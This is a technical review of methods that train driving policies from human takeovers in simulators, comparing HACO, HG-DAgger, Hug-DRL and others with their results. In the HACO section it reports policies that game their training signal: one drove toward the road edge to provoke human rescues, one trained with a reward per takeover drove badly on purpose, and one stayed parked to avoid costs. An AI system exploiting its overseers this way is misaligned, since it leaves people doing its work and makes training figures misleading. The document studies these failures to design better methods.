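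On a four-lane highway, Expert Intervention Learning did much worse than HG-DAgger. All of its test drives ended early because the car crashed or left the road, compared with 85% of HG-DAgger's. It drove the fastest of the main methods compared but covered only about a quarter of HG-DAgger's distance. Zhu and colleagues explain that when a takeover comes late, the method can treat the dangerous driving before it as approved. The policy then becomes overconfident and keeps up its speed until it crashes.

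The difference between Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger varied by location. At a roundabout, 29.9% of Expert Intervention Learning's drives ended early, compared with 36.2% of HG-DAgger's, while at an intersection the two were nearly equal. When the researchers marked a longer period before each takeover as bad, covering all of the last 30 steps, the policy performed poorly, probably because many of those steps were fine.

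In their own method, the human rates how late each takeover was on a four-point scale. A one means the car had made a minor mistake, and a four means it had already crashed or the human could no longer prevent a crash. If a human who tolerates mistakes up to level three takes over, the driving just before the takeover must have been worse than any driving that the same human, or a stricter one, did not interrupt. The method learns a cost for each action from many such comparisons, and trains the policy both to imitate the human and to avoid high-cost actions.

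With this method, 34% of highway drives ended early. That rose to 50% without the extra unsupervised drives the researchers had added to the data, and to 58% when they replaced the human's ratings with rough guesses. The method therefore needs extra work from the human, and it works much better if the ratings are accurate.

HG-DAgger, too, performs worse when takeovers are late. Zhu and colleagues showed this with a simulated walking humanoid, with a program as the expert and the same amount of expert data each time. The average reward was 4,165 with prompt takeovers and 3,343 with late ones.

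*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) instead models how people decide to intervene, so that a policy can learn from steps with and without a takeover. All these methods still rely on the human's action being better than the one it replaced. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot and tended to take over when it stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Most people are probably better at steering a car than a robot arm, but a driver's action during a takeover may still be worse than the policy's.

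### Moving the correction back in time

In *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020) account for the human's reaction time by changing the labels for the moments before a takeover, a method they call *backtracking*. They keep the last M steps of novice driving in memory. When the human takes over, they assume the novice's action M steps earlier was still good, and replace the actions since then with a gradual transition from that action to the human's. They add only these relabeled steps and the human's driving to the training set.

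Their simulated car recorded four frames a second. Suppose M is four, the novice was steering straight (0) one second before the takeover, and the human's first command is −0.4, a left turn on a scale from −1 to 1. Even spacing labels the three frames in between −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, whatever the novice did. The policy learns to start turning about a second earlier and more gently.

This makes sense for a slow drift, where the right early correction is a milder version of the late one. It works less well when the human should have done something different earlier. If the human swerves around a pedestrian at the last moment, the edited labels teach the car to start swerving sooner, although the best action a second earlier may have been to brake. If M is too large, the program overwrites good driving and the car starts correcting before anything is wrong, while too small a value makes the transition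 start from an action that was already a mistake. Bi and colleagues don't report the value they used. Developers who shift recorded corrections earlier in road logs face the same problem.

Their second idea is to teach the policy where the car should be a moment later. One network predicts a *sub-goal*, a compact description of the situation k frames ahead, and another chooses an action to reach it. A human who takes over late may have to steer too sharply at first, but the car is probably back on course by the sub-goal frame, so the delay affects the target less. The researchers tried values of k from 1 to 15 and got the best results with 5 frames, or 1.25 seconds. When k was very small, the policy only reacted to what was in front of it, and when k was large, the second network couldn't learn to reach the sub-goals.

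They tested both ideas in CARLA, a three-dimensional simulator of urban driving, with 80 other vehicles on the map. A separate controller held the car at 50 km/h, while the policy steered and decided when to brake. Training started with behavioural cloning on 30 minutes of driving, followed by rounds of 15 minutes each. The policy that combined backtracking and sub-goals drove the longest and farthest without an intervention, but the researchers show these results only in graphs.

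The design makes it hard to tell how much backtracking compensated for human delay. The expert was partly a simple program that steered along a planned route, and a human took over from it when the car got stuck. A program doesn't have a human's reaction time, so much of the data may have had little delay to correct.

Bi and colleagues also used backtracking, without sub-goals, on a one-tenth-scale truck driving among pedestrians. The amount of intervention data fell over successive rounds, which suggests the truck needed less help. They didn't test any other method on the truck, so the improvement may have come from the additional training data rather than from backtracking.

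### Blending the original policy with a human-like one

The methods above all train one policy to do the driving. HiL-OBC, short for Human-in-the-Loop Online Behavior Cloning, keeps the original driving system and adds a second network trained on human corrections. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*, designed this network to output both an action and a takeover probability, p. The car then carries out

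action = p × (human-like action) + (1 − p) × (original system's action).

This is the gating equation with a fraction in place of 0 or 1. Blending the two actions avoids sudden changes of control, but the average of two good actions can be a bad one. If the original system steers left around a stopped car, the human-like network steers right by the same amount, and p is 0.5, the self-driving car goes straight and hits the stopped one.

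The paper describes two ways of starting a takeover. In its description of the data set, human drivers intervene through the keyboard when the car makes an error. Elsewhere, a rule starts takeovers during both data collection and deployment. The rule adds up how much closer the car is to obstacles than a minimum distance allows, how far it is from the intended path, and how much its current state differs from the predicted one. If the total exceeds a threshold, human actions can override the system.

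The two accounts would be consistent if the rule decided when to ask for help and the human then drove, but Shi and colleagues don't explain it that way. The training formula is clearer. It takes the target for p from the rule, so the network learns to predict when the rule would call for a takeover, even if a human would have taken over earlier or not at all. Humans provide the driving corrections, but HiL-OBC is not a clear example of a human-gated method.

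Shi and colleagues added the network to three existing systems: LMDrive, a driving model that follows language instructions, and two navigation methods called StructNav and LFG. They tested the resulting systems in CARLA on LangAuto, a benchmark of driving routes. The driving score is route completion multiplied by a violation score, which is higher when there are fewer violations. The results below are for the long routes.

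| Original system | Driving score | Change | Route completion | Violation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StructNav | 20.5 → 30.1 | +47.25% | 31.7% → 49.9% | 0.698 → 0.625 |
| LFG | 24.2 → 31.9 | +31.59% | 38.9% → 46.9% | 0.673 → 0.642 |
| LMDrive | 27.0 → 35.6 | +32.12% | 46.9% → 54.8% | 0.724 → 0.650 |

The paper's abstract reports fewer traffic violations along with these gains, but the violation score got worse for all three systems on these routes. The cars scored higher because they drove farther, which also gave them more chances to break a rule. This may explain part of the drop in the violation score. On the two sets of shorter routes, the violation scores improved for all three systems.

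The researchers recorded the human corrections on LangAuto routes too, and don't describe a separate set of routes for testing. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training and testing in the same places.

HiL-OBC can also make a working system worse. LMDrive's driving score fell slightly, from 27.0 on its own to 26.5 with HiL-OBC trained on at most 1,500 frames of human intervention. Shi and colleagues suggest that the network had too few examples to predict takeovers correctly, so it could change the car's action when nothing was wrong. When they trained the network once on a fixed data set, without collecting new corrections as the policy changed, the score dropped to 12.7.

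The human drivers' skill mattered much less. Corrections from inexperienced drivers gave a score of 34.5, against 35.6 for experienced ones. The researchers think this is because the mistakes were obvious and easy to correct in the simulator, so the result may not hold for harder situations on real roads.

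## Training with a human copilot in a simulator: HACO

Methods such as HG-DAgger and Intervention Weighted Regression train a policy to match the human's action at each step, without considering where that action leads. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) introduces Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), which instead uses takeovers for reinforcement learning, so the policy learns from the later consequences of its actions. HACO is a form of *copilot training*, in which a human takes over during driving and the policy learns from both the takeovers and its own free driving.

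After about 50 minutes of supervised practice in the MetaDrive simulator, HACO's policy reached its destination on 83% of test drives without human help. Two versions, each with one part of the method changed, never did. One stayed parked, and the other drove straight at the edge of the road, where a human had always taken over in training.

### Value functions, with and without a reward

Reinforcement learning usually starts with a *reward*, a formula that gives the policy points for good behaviour. In MetaDrive, the policy gets points for speed and for progress towards the destination, plus 20 for arriving. A *value function*, Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward if the car takes action a in situation s and follows its policy afterwards. In this total, each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount, γ, which is 0.99 in HACO. At ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts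 for about 37% of its full size.

A network can learn these values from single steps of driving, using the rule

value now = reward now + γ × value of the next situation.

If the last step of a drive earns 20 points, the step before it gains 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 from that reward, and the step before that gains about 19.6. Over many drives, the rule carries credit for an arrival, or blame for a crash, back to the decisions that led to it.

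Li and colleagues see two problems with using this approach for cars. The policy must get into danger to learn about it, and it is very hard to write one reward that produces overtaking, giving way, emergency stops and negotiation with other drivers. HACO's learner therefore receives neither a reward nor a collision count. The researchers use these only to score policies and to train rival methods. Instead, HACO uses a *proxy value*, a learned score that ranks the human's action above the action it replaced.

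### A session at the wheel

The human watches the simulated car on a screen, with hands on a steering wheel. A session runs as follows.

1. The policy starts untrained, with no behavioural cloning beforehand and no stored data.
2. At each step the policy proposes an action, which consists of steering and either acceleration or braking. The car carries it out unless the human intervenes.
3. When the human expects danger, or sees the car doing something pointless, they press a paddle beside the wheel and drive with the wheel and pedals.
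4. The program stores every step. During a takeover it stores both the human's action and the one that the policy proposed.
5. The program updates its networks throughout the session, so the human is soon supervising a slightly different policy.

HACO is human-gated, like HG-DAgger, but it also learns from the free driving and from the actions that the human overruled.

### What the policy maximises

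Training adjusts the policy to choose actions with a high value of

proxy value + entropy − intervention value.

A network learns the proxy value by minimising the sum of two losses. The first applies only during takeovers:

ranking loss = Q(s, novice's action) − Q(s, human's action).

If the network scores the novice's action at 0.6 and the human's at 0.2, the loss is 0.4. After some training the scores might be 0.1 and 0.9, which gives a loss of −0.8. Li and colleagues took this idea from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from recorded data. The ranking loss has no lower limit, so widening the gap always reduces it, and only the second loss limits the scores.

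The second loss applies to every step, including free driving:

consistency loss = (γ × value of the next situation − Q(s, action carried out))².

This is the ordinary value rule without the reward. If the next situation has a value of 5, the current step should have a value of 4.95, and a step two seconds earlier about 4.1. The value of free driving therefore depends on the situations it leads to, even though the human never labelled it.

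The *entropy* term rewards variety. The policy produces a range of possible actions, the program draws one at random, and entropy measures how spread out the range is. If there were only a few possible actions, choosing one with a probability of 0.5 would earn a bonus of −ln(0.5), or about 0.7, times a weight α, while choosing one with a probability of 0.05 would earn 3.0 times α. Without this bonus, the policy might rarely visit the situations that the human prefers, and then the proxy values there would not spread to earlier steps.

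The randomness in HACO's actions makes the car harder to supervise. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, report that people found it tiring to correct a policy with noisy actions. Their participants rated HACO 2.3 out of 5 for stress and HG-DAgger 3.2, with higher scores meaning more relaxed. But when the researchers removed the randomness from HACO in CARLA, its success rate dropped from 0.40 to 0.20. Each success rate comes from a single run.

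### The cost of a takeover

The *intervention value* estimates how much trouble an action will cause the human later. It builds on a cost that compares the novice's action with the human's:

cost = 1 − (novice's action · human's action) / (length of novice's action × length of human's action).

The fraction is the *cosine similarity* of the two actions. It equals 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so the cost lies between 0 and 2.

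Suppose an action is a pair of numbers, with steering from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right) and pedals from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration). A car ahead slows down. The novice outputs (0, 0.5), which would keep accelerating, and the human takes over with (−0.3, −0.4), turning left and braking. Both vectors have length 0.5, and their dot product is 0 × (−0.3) + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2. The cosine similarity is therefore −0.2 / 0.25 = −0.8, and the cost is 1 − (−0.8) = 1.8. If the novice had started to brake, with (0, −0.5), the similarity would be 0.8 and the cost 0.2.

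Li and colleagues chose the cosine cost because people react late. By the time the human presses the paddle, the novice may already be correcting its own mistake, and a fixed cost would penalise the correction. The cosine cost is low in that case because the two actions are similar, but it doesn't depend on how strong they are. If the novice had proposed (−0.06, −0.08), the cost would be zero even though the human turned and braked five times as hard, and only the ranking loss could teach the policy to brake harder.

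HACO charges the cost only at the first step of a takeover, since the novice's later proposals didn't cause it. A takeover of one second therefore costs as much as one of ten seconds, if the first step is the same. A second network then adds up expected future costs with the same backward rule:

intervention value now = cost now + γ × intervention value at the next step.

If a takeover has a cost of 1.8, HACO assigns a cost of about 1.5 to an action two seconds earlier. It therefore penalizes the drift that leads up to a takeover, whereas Expert Intervention Learning requires someone to choose a cut-off. HACO also penalizes good driving that happened to come before a takeover, but this should matter less with enough data, because similar driving elsewhere will have led to no takeover.

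### The MetaDrive experiment

MetaDrive can generate any number of road layouts. Li and colleagues used 50 scenes for training and another 50 for testing, with moving vehicles, traffic cones and warning triangles along the route. The policy received the car's own state, directions to the destination and 240 lidar-like distance measurements. It received no camera images, but the task was still much more complex than the one in the HG-DAgger experiments.

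One person took part in each experiment. The researchers ran HACO three times and the methods without a human supervisor five times each, but HG-DAgger and Intervention Weighted Regression only once. In the table, "±" is the standard deviation between runs, and a *safety violation* is a unit of cost for a collision with a vehicle or obstacle. All test results are for driving without a human.

| Method | Learns from | Training steps | Violations in training | Violations per test drive | Test success |
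|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | takeovers and free driving | 30,000 | 30 ± 11 | 0.79 ± 0.31 | 0.83 ± 0.04 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | demonstrations and takeovers | 50,000 | 77 | 3.39 | 0.64 |
| HG-DAgger | demonstrations and takeovers | 50,000 | 38 | 2.38 | 0.04 |
| SAC | reward | 1,000,000 | 2,760 ± 950 | 0.73 ± 1.18 | 0.82 ± 0.18 |
| PPO | reward | 1,000,000 | 24,340 ± 3,560 | 3.41 ± 1.11 | 0.69 ± 0.08 |
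| SAC-Lagrangian | reward and collision limit | 1,000,000 | 1,840 ± 490 | 0.72 ± 0.49 | 0.73 ± 0.29 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | reward and collision limit | 1,000,000 | 11,640 ± 4,160 | 1.18 ± 0.83 | 0.51 ± 0.17 |
| CPO | reward and collision limit | 1,000,000 | 4,360 ± 2,220 | 1.71 ± 1.02 | 0.21 ± 0.29 |
| Conservative Q-learning | demonstrations | 36,000 | – | 6.82 ± 5.1 | 0.11 ± 0.07 |
| GAIL | demonstrations and practice | 36,000 | 3,700 ± 2,430 | 4.42 ± 1.89 | 0.13 ± 0.03 |
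| Behavioural cloning | demonstrations | 36,000 | – | 1.00 ± 0.45 | 0.01 ± 0.03 |
| Human driver | – | – | – | 0.16 ± 0.61 | 0.98 |

SAC and PPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, trained here with a penalty for each collision. SAC's policy was about as good as HACO's, with a success rate of 0.82 and slightly fewer violations per test drive. But HACO needed only a thirty-third of the driving and had about a ninetieth of the training collisions, although its collision rate per step driven was only about three times lower. Both policies had far more violations than the human, who had about a fifth as many per drive as HACO.

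HACO outperformed behavioural cloning with less than a quarter of the human driving. The cloned policy learned from an hour of expert driving (36,000 steps) and almost never reached its destination. In HACO's sessions, the human drove for an average of 8,316 of the 30,000 steps, or about 14 of the 50 minutes.

The *takeover rate*, the share of steps under human control, fell gradually during training, and so did the intervention cost per drive. The policy also did well in tests without a human, so the fall must be at least partly due to better driving, not only to a less cautious human.

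To see what the proxy value network had learned, Li and colleagues also mapped its scores with the car at many positions in four scenes. Scores were low near a vehicle merging into the car's lane and around a group of cones. At an intersection without clear path boundaries, they formed a kind of virtual boundary. In another scene, passing a vehicle on the right scored much higher than passing on the left, which the researchers liken to a human preference. These are four selected examples, but they suggest that the network had learned more than how to get out of dangerous situations.

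The low number of collisions in training depends on an attentive human. Li and colleagues prove that the expected discounted number of failures during supervised driving is at most

(ε + κ + γε²K / (1 − γ)) / (1 − γ).

Here ε limits how often the human's own action is unsafe, κ limits how often the human lets an unsafe action pass, and K measures how wide a range of actions the human tolerates. With ε and κ at one in a thousand and K at 1, the limit is about 0.21 failures. The researchers didn't measure ε or κ for their drivers. The proof covers the human and the policy driving together, so it gives no guarantee for the policy driving alone.

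### How a policy learns to be taken over

Li and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time to see what each contributed. These tests also involved real people, and they ran each changed version only once.

| Version | Test success | Test return (total reward per drive) | Violations per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HACO | 0.83 | 349 | 0.79 |
| No intervention value | 0.00 | 85 | 1.07 |
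| Constant cost of 1 per takeover | 0.00 | 23 | 0.42 |
| Rare, long takeovers | 0.397 | 220 | 0.87 |

Without the intervention value, the car drove directly towards the boundary of the road. In training, the human takes over there and steers back, and the ranking loss gives those human actions high scores. The consistency loss then passes part of this value back to the steps that led to the boundary. A policy that maximises the proxy value alone therefore learns to drive into situations where a human will take over. No human took over in the tests, and the car left the road.

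The researchers call this *abuse* of the human, although it can happen without the policy intending to deceive. The proxy value describes how well the human and the policy drive together, so it can be high for a policy that is useless alone. This makes the problem hard to notice during training, when the human keeps the car on the road.

Rewards can lead to the same failure. In a preliminary experiment, Peng and colleagues gave the learner a reward of +1 for every step under human control. The policy learned nothing useful, however much the human helped, because the surest way to earn the reward was to drive badly so that the human would take over.

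Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, had already described the problem in HACO's predecessor, which used a program instead of a human. The program took over when it assigned the learner's action too low a probability, but the learner still received MetaDrive's reward, so it could earn a high reward by making the program drive. To prevent this, the researchers limited the number of takeover steps per drive and added a penalty that grew while the count was above the limit. They found the basic version of this adjustment unstable and added a controller that also responded to accumulated error and to the rate of change.

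HACO's cost is simpler because it needs no target number of takeovers, which would be hard to choose when a human supervises an untrained policy. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), a later method that also uses knowledge of physics, keeps the cosine cost and likewise applies it only at the first step of a takeover.

The form of the cost also matters. With a constant cost of 1 for each takeover, the car stayed at its starting point throughout the tests. Li and colleagues attribute this to badly timed takeovers. If the human steps in just after the novice starts to act correctly, a constant cost penalises the right action as much as a wrong one, and the policy can't learn to drive. The stationary car also had the fewest violations in the table, so a policy can have a low collision count without driving.

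In the last version, the human took over less often and drove for longer each time, and success fell to 0.397. Unlike HG-DAgger, HACO may need frequent takeovers, because it assigns a cost only to the first step of each one, so a few long takeovers provide little data for learning the intervention value. We can't tell whether the lower frequency or the greater length reduced success, since both changed at once. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) also reports that dense takeovers work better, but its method uses HACO's three terms plus one for traffic flow, so the result is little evidence about other kinds of takeover training.

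### Is HG-DAgger really that bad?

HG-DAgger's success rate of 0.04 in MetaDrive is surprising, since it drove a kilometre without a collision in Kelly and colleagues' test car. The harder task, with moving traffic and intersections, probably explains part of the difference. Li and colleagues found that 20,000 cloning labels, twice as many as in the original experiment, were too few to teach basic driving in MetaDrive, so they used 30,000. They then ran four rounds of shared driving, with 5,000 steps each.

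Intervention Weighted Regression, with the same start and number of rounds, reached 0.64. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra weight this method gives takeover steps. If the human drove a quarter of the 20,000 shared steps, HG-DAgger would train on 5,000 takeover steps and 30,000 steps of ordinary driving, so only one example in seven would show how to get out of trouble.

This explanation is plausible. Li and colleagues list the same settings for both methods apart from the weighting, and the explanation fits Mandlekar and colleagues' robot-arm results. But each method had only one run with one person, who may have taken over at different moments in the two sessions. Li and colleagues also report 38.35 and 77.38 training violations, although a total from one run should be a whole number.

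Later studies help to show whether HG-DAgger's poor result came from a weakness in the method or an unlucky run. Peng and colleagues, a team that includes three of the HACO authors, tested all three methods again. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from a separate group based mainly at Tianjin University, tested two of them in its own set of MetaDrive scenes. The table gives success rates in tests without a human.

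| Study | Simulator | HG-DAgger | Intervention Weighted Regression | HACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2022) | MetaDrive | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Peng and colleagues (2025) | MetaDrive, with a keyboard | 0.045 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Peng and colleagues (2025) | CARLA | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | MetaDrive | 0.30 | 0.70 | not tested |

Intervention Weighted Regression beat HG-DAgger every time, which is unlikely to be chance and supports weighting takeovers. HG-DAgger's score varied about tenfold, so 0.04 is a poor estimate of how well the method works in general. In CARLA, HG-DAgger did slightly better than HACO.

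### How far HACO's own result carries over

Peng and colleagues' results also raise doubts about the 0.83 success rate. They ran HACO in MetaDrive for 40,000 steps with each of three input devices, and its success rate was 0.355 with a steering wheel, 0.139 with a keyboard and 0.0 with a gamepad. The steering wheel run is the closest match to the original experiment, but its success rate was less than half as high, and the human had to drive 53% of the time instead of 28%.

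The rerun also used batches of 128 examples instead of 1,024, tripled the learning rate and lowered a setting of the ranking loss from 10 to 1. HACO was only a baseline for the researchers' new method, and baselines often get less tuning. These runs suggest that HACO can fail badly when the settings, input device or person changes. They don't show that the original figure was wrong, and the three original runs agreed closely with each other.

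Peng and colleagues attribute the failure with the gamepad to people's tendency to push its stick all the way, which produces extreme steering and acceleration. In their account, the ranking loss raises the scores of these actions with no upper limit, so the policy quickly learns to drive the same way. They tested stored HACO policies on a straight road in CARLA, where steering should stay close to zero, and found that it became less stable as training went on.

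The original study included a small test in CARLA, where the policy learned from a top-down picture of the road. Li and colleagues trained HACO and PPO in one town and tested them in another. Both had a success rate of 0.35, but HACO needed 8,000 steps, or about ten minutes, while PPO used 500,000. HACO also had fewer safety violations in the tests, at 11.84 compared with 80.84. HACO therefore needed less training data than PPO outside MetaDrive too, but both policies failed on about two thirds of the routes, and the researchers tested no imitation method in CARLA.

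### Learning to drive like a rescuer

Li and colleagues acknowledge that HACO's policies drive more conservatively than policies trained on a reward, moving slowly and often giving way at intersections. They attribute this to the takeovers, because a human who rescues a car from a risky situation usually slows it down. In MetaDrive, SAC's average return was 387 and HACO's was 349, although their success rates were almost the same. The return includes points for speed, so slower driving may explain part of the gap, but SAC also had the advantage of training on that reward.

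The success rate and the number of violations don't reveal that a car drives too slowly, since a slow car can still arrive without a collision. On a real road, it would hold up the traffic behind it. The ranking loss can't correct slow driving, because it scores braking higher than the novice's action whenever the human brakes in a takeover, even if a more skilled driver would have changed lanes and kept going.

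## Choosing among the other copilot methods tested in simulators

HACO's policy gets no reward, so it learns only from what the human does and doesn't correct, and it ended up driving slowly. Other copilot methods keep the reward, change how a takeover affects the scores of other situations, penalize holding up the traffic behind, or let the program determine when to call the human. Researchers tested these methods in simulators, and several of the tests used a program in place of the human.

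### Keeping the reward

From a reward, a policy can learn things that takeovers rarely show, such as smooth steering on an open road. The reward also applies to every step of free driving, but somebody has to write it. *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) keeps the reward in a method called Hug-DRL (human-guidance-based deep reinforcement learning). Its reward takes away points when the car gets close to the road edge or the vehicle ahead, steers sharply, or crashes.

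The human takes full control by turning the steering wheel more than 5 degrees. Control returns to the policy once the wheel has been still for 0.2 seconds. This method is easy to learn, but a person who holds the wheel still halfway through a long bend gives up control without meaning to. The button in the HG-DAgger test car avoided that problem.

One network learns from the reward how valuable each action is. The policy then minimises

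policy loss = −(value of policy's action) + w × (human's action − policy's action)².

The second term applies only to takeover steps, and its weight w depends on how much better the human's action seems to be:

w = λ^k × (max(e^A, 1) − 1).

Here A is the value of the human's action minus the value of the policy's own action, k is the number of the training episode, and λ is slightly below one. If A is 0.5, the part in brackets is about 0.65. With λ at 0.99, the first factor falls to 0.37 after 100 episodes, so w is about 0.24. If the human's action has a lower value than the policy's, w is zero and the policy doesn't copy it. HACO, in contrast, always ranks the human's action higher. But A comes from a network that has learned very little at the start of training, when the policy most needs help.

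Forty people took part in the experiments, using a simulator with a steering wheel and three screens. The policy received a small image that marked the type of each object, and it controlled only the steering. In the training scenario, it had to overtake three slower vehicles on a two-lane road while two pedestrians crossed. Supervised learning gave the policy a basic ability before the human sessions began.

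Ten licensed drivers each trained Hug-DRL and two other methods, IA-RL and HI-RL. IA-RL copies the human's actions with a fixed weight, while HI-RL lets the human control the car but doesn't directly train the policy to copy the human. The average training reward was −0.488 for Hug-DRL, −0.550 for IA-RL, −0.586 for HI-RL and −0.597 for reinforcement learning without a human. Since a collision ended the episode, episode length is also a rough measure of safety during training. Episodes averaged 85.1 steps for Hug-DRL and 64.1 without a human.

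The researchers then tested the trained policies in five new scenarios, along with two policies that learned by imitation alone.

| Policy | What it learned from | Test success |
|---|---|---|
| Hug-DRL | reward, and human actions that seemed better than its own | 100% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | reward | 84.6% |
| DAgger | human actions during takeovers | 84.6% |
| HI-RL | reward, with human control during takeovers | 76.9% |
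| Behavioural cloning | human driving | 73.1% |
| IA-RL | reward, and all human actions during takeovers | 65.3% |

The method called DAgger here was closer to HG-DAgger, because people chose when to intervene and the program recorded only their actions, although they had only partial control of the car. The percentages are all consistent with 26 test drives per policy, which would mean that DAgger's policy failed four times, cloning's seven times and Hug-DRL's never. If DAgger and Hug-DRL were equally good, there would be about a 1 in 16 chance that all four failures were DAgger's. The evidence that Hug-DRL did better than cloning is stronger.

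Both rival methods that combined a reward with human help did worse in these tests than reinforcement learning without a human. Wu and colleagues suggest that some of the human actions were poor and disrupted training. A takeover can therefore make the final policy worse even if it prevents a crash. Hug-DRL's variable weight may protect against this.

### How much people had to do, and how good they had to be

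In most Hug-DRL sessions, people could intervene in only 30 of every 100 episodes, and the screens were off for the rest. In this intermittent mode, people drove for an average of 14.9% of steps, or roughly 6,300 steps over 500 episodes of about 85 steps each. When the same people watched all the time, they drove for 25% of steps. The final rewards were similar in both modes, and people found the intermittent mode less tiring.

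This result is useful in simulators, where an unsupervised crash does no harm, but in a real car somebody would still have to watch during the other 70 episodes.

Wu and colleagues also conclude that the method doesn't require skilled people. They compared the drivers who had practised for 30 minutes with ten newcomers who had not, half of whom had no driving licence. The average reward was −0.21 with the practised group and −0.48 with the newcomers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.11). This is weak support for the conclusion, because the gap was larger than the standard deviation within either group and a test with so few people can easily miss a real difference.

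### Replaying the most useful takeovers

Reinforcement learning programs usually store past steps and train on random samples of them, so a few hundred takeover steps can be drawn too rarely among thousands of steps of free driving. Intervention Weighted Regression solves this by drawing half of each batch from takeovers. Wu, Huang and colleagues introduced PHIL-TD3, a successor to Hug-DRL, in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021). It more often draws the takeover steps that seem most useful.

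Each stored step has a priority, which for free driving is essentially the size of the error in the network's value prediction. For a takeover step, the program adds e^A to that error, where A is again the advantage of the human's action over the policy's. If the error is 0.2, a free-driving step has a priority of 0.2, a takeover step with A = 1 has about 2.9, and one with A = −1 has about 0.57. If the program draws steps in proportion to priority, it draws the good human action about 15 times as often as the free-driving step, and the bad one about three times as often. The policy copies both human actions with the same fixed weight, so the bad one has less influence because it is drawn less often, but it still has some, unlike in Hug-DRL.

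PHIL-TD3 also subtracts 10 points from the reward at the first step of every takeover, the same penalty as for a crash. HACO's car learned to stay parked when it was given a constant penalty like this. That probably didn't happen with PHIL-TD3 because the car couldn't increase its reward by standing still to avoid takeovers. In one scenario the reward penalised any difference from a speed of 5 metres per second, and in the other a separate program controlled the speed.

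The training comparisons used a simulated human, a network trained to imitate people who had driven in a simulator. It took over from every algorithm under the same fixed conditions, which made the comparison fairer. But the researchers set those conditions by hand, so the runs can't show how often a person would have taken over or how well people would have coped.

In one CARLA scenario, the policy controlled the pedals during a left turn across traffic that didn't give way. In the other, it steered through dense motorway traffic. Over five runs per method, PHIL-TD3 took fewer than 50 episodes of the left-turn task to reach the final reward of the best competing method. The researchers describe this as an improvement in learning efficiency of more than 700%, and they report 120% for the motorway task.

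Each policy then drove 50 times in each of six test scenarios. The software ran on a robotic vehicle's computer, but the driving was still simulated in CARLA. PHIL-TD3 had the highest success rate in every scenario. In the standard left turn, it covered an average of 21.28 metres, the full length of the course, while the simulated human that had taught it covered 20.70.

In the motorway scenario with extra and unfamiliar vehicles, PHIL-TD3 covered an average of 77.29 metres, while IA-TD3, a version of the competing fixed-weight method, covered 78.39. Wu and colleagues' statement that PHIL-TD3 had the highest average distance is therefore wrong for that scenario.

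A policy that outperforms its teacher is a good argument for keeping a reward, because imitation alone trains a policy only to match the demonstrator. The reward may also make a method less sensitive to poor human guidance. When the researchers replaced a third of the simulated human's actions with random ones, PHIL-TD3's average test distance hardly changed, and IA-TD3's fell by 2.1%.

### Spreading scores back in time

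Peng and colleagues' Proxy Value Propagation has no reward, like HACO, but it gives the scores fixed targets. During a takeover, the network learns to score the human's action +1 and the action it replaced −1, by minimising

(score of human's action − 1)² + (score of novice's action + 1)².

Unlike HACO's ranking loss, which has no lower limit, this loss stops pushing the scores apart once they reach +1 and −1.

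These labels cover only the takeovers. To give scores to free driving, the method uses temporal-difference learning, the same backward rule as HACO's consistency loss. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, borrow this step and write it with the best action in the next situation:

score now = γ × best score in the next situation.

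Suppose a car approaches a stopped lorry. In situation B, the novice proposes to accelerate, and the human takes over and brakes. Braking in B therefore gets a score of +1, and accelerating gets −1. One step earlier, in situation A, the novice drove straight on and nobody intervened, so that action has no label. Driving straight on in A led to B, where the best available score is +1, so with γ at 0.99 its score moves towards 0.99. The score of the action before that, also unlabelled, moves towards 0.98.

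In this example, the −1 doesn't lower the score for driving on in A, because the car can still brake in B. Driving on therefore gets a high score even though it led to a takeover. This is reasonable if the policy has learned to brake in B, but disastrous if it hasn't, as with HACO's policy when it had no intervention value. If the update uses the policy's own next action instead of the best one, and the policy still accelerates in B, the score for driving on in A moves towards −0.99 until the policy learns to brake.

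### Applying a correction to predicted situations

A takeover also keeps the situations that would have followed out of the training data. If the human brakes early, the car never gets close to a lorry, so the data contains no examples of what to do there. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) fills this gap with predicted situations.

1. Once a second, the program predicts the car's path for the next ten steps, assuming that it keeps repeating the novice's current action. It shows the path to the human as a row of dots.
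2. The human takes over if the dots lead to a crash or off the road.
3. At each takeover step, the program stores the human's action for imitation. It also predicts the next few situations that the car would have reached under the novice's action.
4. For the current situation and each predicted one, it records that the human's action is better than the novice's.

The policy trains on two losses. One is ordinary behavioural cloning on the human's driving. The other is a preference loss, adapted from a method for training language models to translate:

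preference loss = −ln σ(β × (ln p(human's action) − ln p(novice's action))).

Here p is the probability (strictly, the probability density) that the policy gives to an action, β is 0.1, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the policy gives both actions the same probability, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.58 if the human's action is ten times as likely as the novice's, and rises to 0.81 if the reverse is true. Unlike cloning, this loss also trains the policy to avoid the novice's action.

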